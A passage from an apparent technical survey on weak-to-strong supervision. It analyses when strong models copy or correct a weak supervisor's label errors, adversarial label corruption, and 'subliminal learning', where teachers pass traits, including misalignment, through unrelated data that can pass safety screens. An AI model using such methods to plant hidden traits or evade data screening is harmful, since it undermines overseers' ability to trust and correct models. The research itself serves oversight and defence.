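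The effect on photographs was much smaller. Oyen and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with four methods designed for noisy labels, and made errors more likely for images that looked similar to another class. With 20% of labels wrong, accuracy averaged 88.2%, compared with 88.5% when errors depended only on the class. With 40% wrong, the averages were 77.3% and 78.3%. Some individual differences were larger. One method lost 8 points when errors depended on the image, while another gained 17. The simulated data therefore shows how much damage such errors can do, but a typical supervisor's errors may do far less.

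### A strong model that detects the hidden feature

For an ideal classifier, the tipping point applies separately to each group of inputs that the classifier can distinguish. A supervisor's overall error rate of 12% is well below the 50% limit for a yes/no task, but its error rate may be above 50% in some group that the strong model can distinguish.

The hidden feature $Z$ creates such a group. $Z$ holds for 20% of the items, and the supervisor mislabels 56% of those and 1% of the rest, but the team's embedding contains no information about $Z$. Suppose the strong model has plenty of data and can otherwise work out the true answers, and the supervisor errs as often on items whose true answer is yes as on items whose true answer is no.

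If the strong model can't detect $Z$ either, it can't tell which items have unreliable labels. In every group of inputs that it can distinguish, 88% of the weak labels are right. The model therefore gives the true answer a probability of 0.88 and gets every item right.

If the strong model can detect $Z$ but not which $Z$ items the supervisor gets wrong, it learns to give the wrong answer on all of them, because the supervisor's labels on $Z$ items are correct only 44% of the time. Its error rate is then 20%, compared with the supervisor's 12%.

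A strong model that could also detect which $Z$ items the supervisor mislabels would copy exactly those errors. The supervisor's other errors, on 1% of the remaining items, would still average out. The table applies these rates to 100,000 new items, of which the supervisor would mislabel 12,000.

| What the strong model can detect | Its error rate | Supervisor's errors it repeats | New errors it makes |
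|---|---|---|---|
| Not $Z$ | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| $Z$, but not which $Z$ items fail | 20% | 11,200 | 8,800 |
| $Z$ and which $Z$ items fail | 11.2% | 11,200 | 0 |

Correcting the labels with a single error rate of 12% doesn't help. For a strong model that detects $Z$, let $f$ be the corrected probability of the true answer on a $Z$ item. The correction solves

$$0.12 + 0.76 f = 0.44$$

which gives an $f$ of 0.42. The model's probability of the true answer has moved from 0.44 to 0.42, slightly in the wrong direction. The correction assumes that the labels are more reliable than they are on these items, so it treats the majority of wrong labels as even stronger evidence. Correction by slice does no better, because every cluster has the same 12% error rate.

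If the team knew $Z$, it could use the right error rate for these items, 56%. The equation would then be $0.56 - 0.12 f = 0.44$, which gives $f = 1$. Even reversing the labels on all $Z$ items would cut the strong model's error from 20% to 0%, since 56% of those labels would then be right. The dataset would still have 9,600 wrong labels, only a fifth fewer than before, so the number of wrong labels is a poor guide to how well a strong model will do.

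The result also depends on the supervisor's error rate within $Z$. If the supervisor mislabeled 45% of $Z$ items and 3.75% of the others, the overall rate would still be 12%, but a strong model that detected $Z$ would answer everything correctly. Real models have limited data and don't switch so sharply at 50%. They may also detect $Z$ only partially, and so make mistakes on only some $Z$ items.

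Two of the other patterns are less dangerous because the error rate never exceeds 50%. The supervisor with a slight preference for longer answers is wrong about at most 16% of any group defined by length, and the one that misjudges polite complaints and rude praise is wrong about at most 24% of any combination of tone and verdict. A strong model that detects these patterns becomes less confident but still chooses the right answer, unless it also detects something that identifies the errors more precisely. The loss of confidence matters if the team uses the model's scores and not just its answers, as it would with a reward model.

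The name lookup with 600 ambiguous words is more dangerous, because it is wrong every time one of them appears. A strong model that learns a separate rule for each word will copy all 12,000 errors, but one that recognizes names from the surrounding sentence may correct most of them.

### Correction by neighbours

A strong model can correct a wrong label without already knowing the truth if it treats similar inputs alike. Suppose it gives a film review and its paraphrases the same answer. If it copies a wrong label on the review, it also gets the paraphrases wrong. When most of the paraphrases are labeled correctly, copying the error makes the model fit its training data worse.

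Lang and colleagues turned this into a theorem. Take the items of one true class, and suppose the supervisor mislabels a share $\alpha$ of them, which must be less than half. Each item has a set of neighbours, which may be its paraphrases or the inputs close to it in some representation. The theorem requires that correctly labeled items have many mislabeled neighbours. More precisely, if the strong model is right on a large enough share of the correctly labeled items, the neighbours of those items must make up at least $c$ times that share of the mislabeled ones. This property is called expansion. If the model also fits the weak labels reasonably well, its true error on the class is at most the sum of three terms:

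- the rate at which it disagrees with the weak labels
- $\alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$
- a penalty for items where the model gives different answers to neighbours

Without the expansion assumption about neighbours, the middle term would be $\alpha$ and the bound could never be lower than the supervisor's own error rate. Expansion makes the term smaller, and negative when $c$ is above two thirds.

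Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews with a crude supervisor. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and gave no label if the counts were equal. The strong model was a linear classifier on embeddings from a pretrained language model, and a review's neighbours were its paraphrases. The last column of the table gives the worst result from five training runs.

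| True class | Expansion $c$ | Weak label error | Bound on the strong model's error | Strong model's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

Training corrected most of the errors on negative reviews but brought no net improvement on positive ones. The strong model disagreed with the weak labels on up to 29% of positive reviews, so it corrected many wrong labels, but it made about as many new mistakes. The measured expansion differed between the two classes in the direction the theorem predicts. But this is one dataset with two classes, and expansion was only approximated, because finding the set with the worst expansion is computationally intractable.

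A strong model that only counts words, however, would copy all of the same supervisor's errors, because it could fit the weak labels perfectly by giving weight to "incredible" and "horrible" and ignoring everything else. Lang and colleagues use this case to explain why the theory has to include the strong model's representation.

Under expansion, training tends to correct wrong labels that are surrounded by correct ones, which are the errors that a slice search misses because they are hard to find by clustering. A group of neighbours that are nearly all mislabeled is easy to find, but without correction the strong model will probably learn it. Neighbours here are items that the strong model treats alike. A model that detects $Z$ can separate $Z$ items from the others, and most $Z$ items are mislabeled, so the theorem does not guarantee that training will correct them.

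Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, extend this theory to errors on difficult items. They divide the patterns in the data into easy ones, which both models can use, and hard ones, which only the strong model can use. Some items contain both. The supervisor uses the easy pattern to label these items correctly, and the strong model can then learn the hard pattern from them and apply it to items that contain only the hard pattern.

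Suppose a supervisor recognizes complaints by the word "refund" but doesn't understand sarcasm. A strong model can learn that sarcasm signals a complaint from sarcastic messages that also mention a refund. It can't learn this from sarcastic messages without the keyword, because their labels are too unreliable. The useful data for learning a hard pattern like sarcasm is therefore limited to items that also contain the easy pattern, however large the dataset is. In a simulation by Shin and colleagues, the strong model performed poorly when there were few such items, improved sharply as their share grew, and eventually came close to the performance of a model trained on true labels.

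A chess-puzzle experiment by Burns and colleagues shows that a strong model doesn't always extend what it learns to harder cases. They fine-tuned models on easy puzzles with correct solutions, so there were no wrong labels to copy. The models improved on average, but on the hardest puzzles they were no better than before fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. A team whose supervisor fails on difficult items should therefore not assume that the strong model will correct those errors just because it is more capable.

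### The part of an error that a model can represent

Expansion explains when a strong model corrects errors, but not which part of an error it keeps. We can answer this exactly in a simpler setting, where the strong model is linear and outputs a weighted sum of fixed features. When it trains on weak labels with squared loss and enough data, it learns the weighted sum closest to those labels. Training therefore projects the labels onto the span of the features, which removes any part of the labels that is uncorrelated with every feature.

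Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, applied this to a weak and a strong model that both learn linear functions of their own features. Let $P_w$ and $P_s$ be the projections for the weak and the strong model, adjusted for regularization, and let $y$ be the list of true labels for $n$ items. The average squared difference between a strong model trained on weak labels and the same model trained on true labels is approximately

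$$\frac{1}{n}\left\lVert P_s (I - P_w)\, y \right\rVert^2$$

The weak model's errors come from $(I - P_w)\,y$, the part of the true labels that it can't express. Multiplying by $P_s$ keeps only the part of this term that the strong model can express. So the strong model copies the supervisor's errors only to the extent that its own features can express them.

In an example from Xue and colleagues, the true label is a random number with mean 0 and variance 1. The strong model has a feature equal to the label, while the weak model has only a noisy version of it. The weak model's best prediction is 60% of the true value plus noise. Its average squared error is 0.40, with 0.16 from shrinking every prediction towards zero and 0.24 from the noise. A strong model trained on these predictions has an error of 0.16. It copies the shrinkage because its feature can express it, but it doesn't copy the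 noise, which is unrelated to the feature.

The strong model in this example also has a very large number of meaningless features, which let it reproduce the weak labels almost perfectly on the training items, including the noise. Xue and colleagues prove that this memorization doesn't affect its predictions on new inputs. Near-perfect agreement with the weak labels during training therefore doesn't prove that a model will repeat the errors on new inputs. But if a team uses the strong model to relabel the items it was trained on, the model will reproduce the memorized errors.

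*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for high-dimensional regression. The strong model copies the supervisor's error in full in the directions it has learned, while training suppresses the error in other directions. The supervisor's blind spots also limit the strong model's performance, because fitting the supervisor's labels makes it discard information it could have used.

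Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, state the result for any supervisor, including one that isn't a trained model. Let $y$ be the true label, $e$ the supervisor's error, and $P$ the strong model's projection. The weak labels are $y + e$, so the strong model outputs $P(y + e)$, and its own error is $Pe - (I-P)y$. The two parts are uncorrelated, so their squares add:

$$\text{strong model's risk} = \lVert (I-P)\,y \rVert^2 + \lVert P e \rVert^2$$

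Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ denotes an average square. The first term is the error that the strong model would have even with perfect labels. The second is the part of the supervisor's error that the strong model can represent. The rest of the supervisor's error, $(I-P)\,e$, has no effect.

In an example from Li and Cai, a strong model does better or worse than its supervisor depending on which of the supervisor's errors it can represent. The supervisor has an average squared error of 5, divided into components of 4 and 1 in two different directions, and the strong model can represent only one of the directions. With perfect labels, the strong model's error would be 2. If it can represent the smaller component, its error is $2 + 1 = 3$, which is lower than the supervisor's. If it can represent the larger one, its error is $2 + 4 = 6$, which is higher.

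For this reason, the more accurate of two supervisors may be the worse teacher. In Li and Cai's simulations, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the strong model was 0.70 when errors had no particular direction and 0.34 when they did. All of their experiments use synthetic data, so they leave open how often this happens in practice. Their formula requires squared loss and a linear model, so it doesn't directly cover the yes/no example with $Z$, where a small change in the supervisor's error rate can move many answers across the 50% line at once.

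### Why unlabeled data can't settle the question

Li and Cai prove that a team cannot, in general, predict what the strong model will copy by comparing the weak labels with the strong model's outputs, even on many unlabeled items. Their proof uses two hypothetical worlds that look the same without gold labels.

Each input consists of three fair coin flips, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each +1 or −1. The supervisor's label is $2u + z + v$. The strong model can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so after training it outputs $2u + z$. The true label is $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ in one world and $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ in the other.

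| True label | Supervisor's squared error | Strong model's squared error |
|---|---|---|
| $\tfrac{1}{2}u + v$ | 3.25 | 4.25 |
| $-\tfrac{1}{2}u - v$ | 11.25 | 8.25 |

Training makes the error larger in one world and smaller in the other. But the inputs, the weak labels and the strong model's outputs are identical in both, so the team can't use them to tell which world it is in. Any method that uses only this information, even with unlimited data, will be wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Li and Cai also include a second supervisor for which the effects of training in the two worlds are swapped, so the team can't tell which supervisor to trust more either.

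The missing information is small, however. If $g$ is the weak label and $s$ the strong model's output, the improvement from training is

$$\mathbb{E}[g^2] - \mathbb{E}[s^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[y\,(g - s)]$$

Only the last term involves the true label, and a team can estimate it by averaging over gold items. The number of gold labels needed depends on how large the improvement is and how noisy the labels are, not on the number of dimensions in the strong model's representation.

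This seems to conflict with another result from Xue and colleagues, who predict performance without any labels. They calculate the largest effect that $P_s(I - P_w)$ can have on any set of labels, which requires only the two models' representations of unlabeled inputs. Across 150 small transformers and 52 language models, this number correlated strongly with the strong model's error after training. The correlation held even when they fine-tuned an entire 7-billion-parameter model, although the theory assumes fixed features.

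Xue and colleagues know how the supervisor produced its labels. If the supervisor is a model that learned from correct labels, its representation limits the mistakes it is likely to make. A human annotator or a keyword rule has no comparable representation to inspect. Li and Cai show that knowing how the labels were produced can reduce or even remove the need for gold labels, but isn't always enough. The number from Xue and colleagues describes a pair of models, so it can help a team rank possible supervisors but doesn't indicate which items the strong model will get wrong.

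### How training affects what the model copies

Factors other than the strong model's representation also affect which errors it copies. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists three explanations from earlier theory for why a strong model outperforms its supervisor: greater capacity, more or different regularization, and training that stops before the model has absorbed the supervisor's errors. The paper examines strong models with none of these advantages, which have the same set of possible functions as their supervisors and are trained to convergence. It treats the number of weakly labeled items as a separate factor.

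*On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) analyzes regularization in ridge regression, a linear method with a penalty on large weights. A supervisor trained with too small a penalty fits some of the noise in its training labels. A strong model with a suitable penalty can remove part of this noise and do better than the supervisor. If the supervisor's penalty is already optimal or too large, a strong model that uses the same kind of penalty can't improve on it. An excessive penalty systematically shrinks all of the supervisor's predictions, and further shrinking can't undo that.

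Regularizing the strong model more heavily might reduce copying, but Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement in language models from stronger weight decay, dropout or low-rank updates. They note that their strong models were already bad at imitating the weak labels, so regularization might matter more when imitation is easy.

Most of the theory also assumes that the strong model's features stay fixed, but fine-tuning changes them. Moniri and Hassani studied a simple two-layer network in which the features can change, and found that a pretrained strong model can learn an easy, task-specific component from its supervisor while retaining from pretraining a harder component that the supervisor never learned. But a model that barely represents $Z$ at the start might also come to represent it better during fine-tuning, because that helps it predict the weak labels. So analyzing the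 strong model's features before training can't rule out that it will learn an error that depends on $Z$.

### Errors that the strong model detects and the auditor doesn't

Scattered errors are hard for the team to find but often harmless, because the strong model may not find a pattern in them either. The harmful errors are those that the strong model can predict but the team can't. A failed search doesn't show which kind remains, so it isn't evidence that the remaining errors will average out.

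The harmful case can arise when the team's embedding lacks a feature that the strong model has. The team can repeat the slice search and refit the correctness predictor using the strong model's own hidden states, preferably after that model has trained on the weak labels. If those states encode $Z$, a predictor may find it.

The strong model also has far more labels to learn from than the team, an advantage that remains even if both use the same representation. To copy an error, it only has to learn what the supervisor tends to answer, and it has 100,000 weak labels for this. The team has only 1,000 gold labels from which to learn where those answers are wrong. In the name-lookup example, the strong model gets 20 consistent wrong labels for each ambiguous word, which may well be enough to learn from, while the team has no gold label for most of these words.

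Copying is usually easier to measure than to predict. The team can train the strong model on the weak labels, keep the gold items out of the training data, and compare three answers for each gold item: the true one, the weak label and the strong model's. Of the 1,000 gold items, about 120 will have wrong weak labels. The share of these that the strong model also gets wrong shows how much it copies, with a margin of error of at most 9 percentage points. In the example with $Z$, a model that can't detect $Z$ would repeat none of the 120 errors. One that can would repeat about 112 and also get about 88 of the other 880 items wrong. All of the about 200 items it gets wrong would have $Z$, which gives experts a better chance of recognizing what they have in common.

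If the team has already used its gold labels, it can learn a lot from 50 new ones on items where the strong model disagrees with the weak label. A strong model that doesn't detect $Z$ disagrees with 12% of the weak labels and is right whenever it disagrees, so all 50 gold labels would match its answers. One that detects $Z$ but not which $Z$ items fail disagrees with 9.6% of the weak labels and is right about one time in twelve, so about 4 of the 50 would match. The gold labels therefore distinguish the two models much more clearly than the disagreement rates do.

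Items where the strong model and the supervisor disagree can't reveal the errors they share. A model that detects both $Z$ and which $Z$ items fail would disagree with the weak labels on only 0.8% of items. It would be right on all of these but would repeat 11,200 of the supervisor's 12,000 errors. The team therefore also needs gold labels on a random sample of items where the two agree. For this model, about 11% of the labels they agree on would be wrong.

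## Errors scattered by an adversary or carried by hidden signals

Most of the errors discussed so far were unintentional. An adversary who controls the labels can choose the errors that do the most harm, so the overall error rate doesn't predict the damage well. No learning method is guaranteed to undo chosen errors in 12% of the labels, although a strong model can average out random errors at that rate.

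### A limit on what a learner can guarantee

Kearns and Li (1993), in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, considered an adversary who controls a random share $b$ of the training examples and can replace each of them with anything. The adversary knows the right answers and the internal state of the learning algorithm, and has unlimited computing power. They proved that no learner can then guarantee an error rate below

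$$\frac{b}{1-b}$$

When $b$ is 12%, the limit is 13.6% for any algorithm and any dataset size. Random label noise does much less harm, since its threshold on a yes/no task is 50%.

The proof constructs two situations that produce the same data. Suppose two rules for spotting complaints differ only on refund requests, which one rule classifies as complaints and the other doesn't. Of the team's 100,000 items, 88,000 are genuine, including 12,000 refund requests. The adversary supplies the other 12,000 items, all of them refund requests with the wrong label. If refund requests are complaints, the genuine ones are labeled "yes" and the adversary's are labeled "no". If they aren't, the labels are reversed. Either way, the team sees 24,000 refund requests, half labeled "yes" and half labeled "no". Whichever label the learner chooses for refund requests is wrong in one of the two situations, where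 it misclassifies 12,000 of the 88,000 genuine items, or 13.6%.

A learner that answers "yes" to a random half of the refund requests is wrong about only half of them in both situations. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved that randomizing this way can halve the limit in general, and worked out the limits for adversaries with other powers. The table shows these limits for a corruption rate of 12%.

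| What the adversary can change | Limit with fixed answers | Limit with randomized answers |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and labels of a random 12% of items | 13.6% | 6.8% |
| Labels only, on any 12% of items | 24% | 12% |
| Inputs and labels of any 12% of items | 24% | 18% |

The middle row applies to a team that chose its own inputs and got the labels from someone else. If refund requests make up 24% of the items, an adversary who can change 12% of all labels can reverse half of those on refund requests, leaving them evenly split.

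An adversary's freedom to choose which items to corrupt can matter even more when the learner has limited computing power. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves this for learning problems with a fixed distribution of inputs. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, an efficient algorithm can solve some of these problems when the adversary corrupts a random subset, but no efficient algorithm reaches 51% accuracy on them when the adversary chooses a subset a hundred times smaller. These problems are artificial, and the gap disappears for algorithms that must work with any distribution of inputs.

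### What trusted data adds

These limits apply to learners without gold labels. In the example, one gold label on a refund request would show which rule is right. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) turned this idea into a general model. The learner has a small verified sample from the real distribution and a large dataset in which only a share $\alpha$ of the points come from that distribution. The other points can be arbitrary.

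An algorithm first uses the untrusted data to produce a short list of candidate answers, at least one of which is close to the truth. It then uses the verified sample to select one. The number of verified points needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so choosing among 1,000 candidates takes about three times as many points as choosing among 10.

The list can be short because false data can shift the answer a lot only if it looks different from the real data, and the algorithm can then separate it by clustering. Charikar and colleagues proved versions of this for problems such as estimating an average. If most of the data is real, the error is at most a constant times the spread of the real data. If most of it is false, the bound grows roughly as $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is the share of data that is real, so cutting that share to a quarter roughly doubles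 the bound.

Extra gold labels don't remove this error. *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates* (2025) notes that in typical results of this kind, the error depends on $\alpha$ and does not shrink as the verified sample grows. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) traces the problem to the first step, where earlier algorithms produced lists in which even the best candidate was inaccurate.

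Gold labels also have to cover every point in dispute. If the disputed items belonged to hundreds of small, unrelated types, like the ambiguous words in the name lookup, most types would have no gold label, and the learner would still have to guess the answers for those types.

Trusted inputs can help even without labels. Blanc showed that if an adversary can change the inputs and labels of any 12% of items, a clean sample of unlabeled inputs lowers the error limit for randomized answers from 18% to 12%. *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) gives an algorithm with error at most $b + \varepsilon$. Its reference sample grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^4$, so halving $\varepsilon$ requires at least 16 times as many items.

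The adversary with a secret key reverses labels in a pattern that nobody else can tell from chance, so the team can't find the errors, but the strong model can't learn them either. Experiments with language models show, however, that data that looks normal can sometimes do much harm.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) discovered an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same model, the student, on the numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favorite animal 48 percentage points more often than before, although Cloud, Le and colleagues had removed any output that mentioned the trait. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same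 way, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can pass a trait from a teacher model to a student model when their meaning is fixed. Both models were GPT-4.1 nano. The teacher, told to love a certain animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals, and a second model discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. The student trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. In a harder version, the sentences were insults about the teacher's favorite animal, such as calling dolphins "vicious bullies". The table shows the rise in preference for the animal, in percentage points, compared with a student trained on paraphrases from a neutral teacher.

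| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Insulting sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | not tested |
| Elephant | +2.6 | not tested |
| Wolf | +2.1 | not tested |

A student trained to repeat insults about dolphins came to like dolphins more. In a further check, another model found softened or reversed insults in fewer than 0.5% of the paraphrases, so these are unlikely to explain the change. But no person checked whether the paraphrases were faithful, and the effect was strong for only two of the five animals.

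In these experiments the teacher writes the training text, whereas a weak supervisor only labels it. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026) used a setup closer to weak supervision. A neutral student wrote five number sequences for each prompt, and a copy of the same model, told to love an animal, acted as judge. Each sequence's score was how much more likely it was under the judge's instructions than under neutral ones. The researchers labeled the highest-scoring sequence as preferred and the lowest-scoring one as rejected, and trained the student on these pairs.

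When the judge favored cats, the student's preference for cats rose by 5.5 on the paper's scale. Swapping the two labels in every pair lowered it by 7.9, so the labels must have carried the trait. The effect was weakest for pandas. The main experiments used the judge's exact probabilities, which an ordinary annotator doesn't provide.

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) used a judge's scores as the reward in a common form of reinforcement learning, in which the student sees only its own attempts and their scores. They tested 48 combinations of student, judge, text type and pair of animals, and found reliable transfer in 17. The effects were small. A mid-range effect changed the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several of the 17 settings the student named nearly the same animals as before. The same procedure also transmitted undesirable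 traits, such as rudeness, and some of these did appear in the student's answers.

For a team with weak labels, the main limitation of this research is that it concerns traits more than errors. Neither of two number sequences is objectively better, so a gold label could not show that the judge's choice was wrong. A supervisor could label every item correctly and still pass on a trait through its choice among equally good answers, and an audit based on error rates would not detect it. These experiments also don't show that a supervisor's mistakes on yes/no questions would spread in this way.

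### Why the transfer usually needs a shared base model

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough training step on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the output is about. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) restate this theorem in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*.

A short calculation shows why. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the teacher's parameters and the student's, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its parameters, for some input. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by approximately $J\Delta$. One step of gradient descent on the squared difference moves the student's parameters by a positive multiple of $J^\top J\Delta$. The overlap between this step and the direction of the teacher is

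$$\Delta^\top J^\top J\,\Delta = \lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap can't be negative for any input. A student with different starting parameters has different derivatives, so nothing guarantees that its steps lead towards the teacher.

The calculation covers teachers that acquired their trait through training. Many experiments instead give the teacher a prompt, which leaves its parameters unchanged. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offered an explanation for this case in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They averaged the difference between the teacher's internal activations with and without the prompt, which gives a single direction in activation space. Adding this direction to an unprompted model was enough to produce data that passed on the trait. Removing it from a prompted teacher eliminated nearly all of the effect.

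The student learned a similar direction during fine-tuning, and resetting its activations along that direction removed over half of the acquired behavior. The account also predicts which traits will transfer to the student. For four of the 16 animals tested on Qwen2.5-7B, adding the direction did not make the model name the animal, and the student acquired none of these four preferences.

Because each model represents concepts in its own way, a direction from one model should not help with data from another. Blank and colleagues found that directions from OLMo-3 made the numbers written by Qwen2.5 harder to predict. They also found no subliminal learning when they updated all of a student's weights. It appeared only with low-rank training, which adds a small set of new parameters, and with optimizers like Adam that scale each parameter's updates separately.

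Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, dispute that a single direction fully explains the effect. In Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, students learned the direction when it had been added to the teacher. Students of prompted teachers acquired the preference too, but did not learn the direction. Blank and colleagues ran their main interventions on other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 3 4B. But their method of predicting which traits will pass to the student also worked on Llama 3.1 8B, so the choice of model is unlikely to explain the whole disagreement. The interventions are good evidence for the two models they covered, but a search for one direction could miss the trait in other models.

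Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights that teacher and student share. This increased the transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama, which suggests that the link between owls and certain numbers is an accident of each model's weights rather than an association learned from text, so the link would differ between models.

The experiments with judges fit this explanation. When the judge came from a different model family, its preference for an animal still affected its scores, but Kim and Choi detected no transfer to the student. However, traits can sometimes pass between different models. Gisler and colleagues cite earlier work in which this happened between different base models through ordinary text, although traces of the trait remained in the wording. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that selected subsets of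 an existing preference dataset made several unrelated models sycophantic or misaligned.

### Single examples and whole datasets

A signal that is too weak to detect in one example can be obvious in the average of many. Suppose a trait shifts some measurable property of each example by 0.05 standard deviations. Given one affected and one normal example, someone who uses this property to pick the affected one will be right 51.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. But the averages of 10,000 affected and 10,000 normal examples will differ by about 3.5 standard errors, which would rarely happen by chance, though the hard part is finding the right property to measure.

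Data attribution uses gradients to estimate how much each training example contributed to a certain behavior, regardless of what the example is about. Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested it as a filter in *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, using three models with three animals each. The best method, EK-FAC, was fairly consistent when it scored single tokens. To measure this, they trained one student on the highest-scoring tenth of the tokens and another on the lowest-scoring tenth. The gap in preference for the animal between these students was 0.25 to 1.3 times the full effect of subliminal learning.

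Scoring whole examples was less reliable. It worked reasonably well for Qwen2.5-3B, poorly for Llama-3.2-1B and hardly at all for OLMo-3-7B, except when the animal was a dog. This is probably because a few tokens in each example carry the signal and the others dilute it. The method also requires someone to specify the behavior in advance, so it can only trace traits that are already suspected.

Screening also has limits against deliberate attacks. In October 2026, Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. In November 2026, Clarke and colleagues found that harmful data can be more dangerous when mixed with clean data than alone.

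Methods that use the whole dataset have had some success. Kim and Choi found that the judges' scores favored strings sharing letters with the animal's name in all 22 settings where the student wrote invented syllables, a pattern that emerges from comparing many scores. Hadley and Gultepe averaged the original model's gradients over a dataset and found that the result pointed weakly towards the teacher's trait. This worked only when they had added the trait's direction to the teacher by hand, and was clearer in Gemma than in Llama. Averaging the model's activations revealed nothing. SALVE, the method in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, also detected the traits hidden in preference data that affected several different models.

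Egan and colleagues went a step further and recovered a trait without knowing what to look for. Their method, STIFLE, needs several datasets on different tasks from the same teacher. It fine-tunes the same base model on each one and records the change in parameters, $\Delta_j$. What the model learns about the tasks should differ between datasets, while the teacher's trait should appear in all of them to a similar degree. If $\bar\Delta$ is the average change and $S$ is the covariance matrix of the changes, the estimated direction of the trait is proportional to

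$$S^{-1}\bar\Delta$$

Multiplying by $S^{-1}$ shrinks components along directions in which the datasets disagree. For any direction, let $\rho$ be the variance of the changes along it divided by the square of their average, so a lower $\rho$ means more consistent changes. If the trait's $\rho$ is at most a tenth of the $\rho$ of any skill the datasets teach, and the other assumptions hold, at most about 1% of the estimate's squared length lies outside the trait's direction.

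They tested the method on ten tasks, including number sequences, code and news summaries, with animal preferences as traits. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and subtracted it from the model's update. With the right amount of subtraction, the preference disappeared and the model still performed well on the task. Pushing the model far in the same direction made it mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France, so a person could recognize the trait without having suspected it.

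All these tests used one model, Qwen2.5-7B, with low-rank training and a teacher given the same prompt for every task. STIFLE also returns a direction whether or not a trait exists, so someone has to check what the direction does. A team could try STIFLE if one supervisor had labeled several different tasks, but a trait that appears on only some of them might not be consistent enough to find.

A successful search of this kind can show that a supervisor's labels carry an unwanted influence, which is a reason to change the supervisor or remove the influence from the strong model. It doesn't show which 12,000 labels are wrong, and finding them still requires gold labels.

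## Correcting labels when no slice can be found

A team that can't reverse labels cluster by cluster can still change how the strong model learns from them. The least demanding remedies change only the training run. Others use up gold labels, and the most demanding require new information about the items or another supervisor.

### Averaging out random slips

If the errors are random slips, more weak labels are enough to compensate for them. A 12% slip rate shrinks the difference between the average label on true yeses and on true noes from 1 to 0.76, so the strong model needs roughly $1/0.76^2 \approx 1.7$ times as many labels to learn a pattern equally well. The team's 100,000 labels are then as useful as about 58,000 correct ones, and the team would need another 73,000 weak labels to match 100,000 correct ones.

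More data makes the strong model more likely to copy errors that it can predict. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weak labels, plain training should make the strong model imitate its supervisor perfectly, giving a PGR of zero. Stopping early can help, because strong models often learn the task before they learn the supervisor's mistakes. On language tasks, stopping when performance on true labels peaked raised the PGR by 15 percentage points over training to the end. Stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels peaked achieved only about a third of that gain.

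Burns and colleagues don't consider the first version a valid method because it uses the true answers. But a team with gold labels can set some aside for this purpose. If two versions of the model give different answers on 3% of items, they will differ on about 30 of 1,000 gold items, and the margin of error for the difference in their accuracy is about 1 percentage point.

The auxiliary confidence loss rewards the strong model for keeping to its own answers:

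$$L = (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), w(x)) + \alpha\,\mathrm{CE}(f(x), \hat f(x))$$

Here $f(x)$ is the strong model's probability of "yes", $w(x)$ is the weak label, and $\hat f(x)$ is the strong model's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1. CE is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for a prediction that differs from its target. The weight $\alpha$ starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest models and 0.5 for the others. The loss is equivalent to training on a weighted average of the weak label and the model's own answer, with weight $\alpha$ on the model's answer. If $\alpha$ is 0.75, the weak label is "yes" and the model's answer is "no", the target is 0.25, so the model keeps its answer but becomes less certain.

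With the smallest supervisor and the largest strong model, this loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller strong models, it did slightly worse than plain training. Goel, Strüber and colleagues used the same loss in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), with supervisors of 1 to 3 billion parameters and strong models of 7 to 9 billion. The average accuracies they report imply a PGR of about 46%, so the 80% is probably close to the best case.

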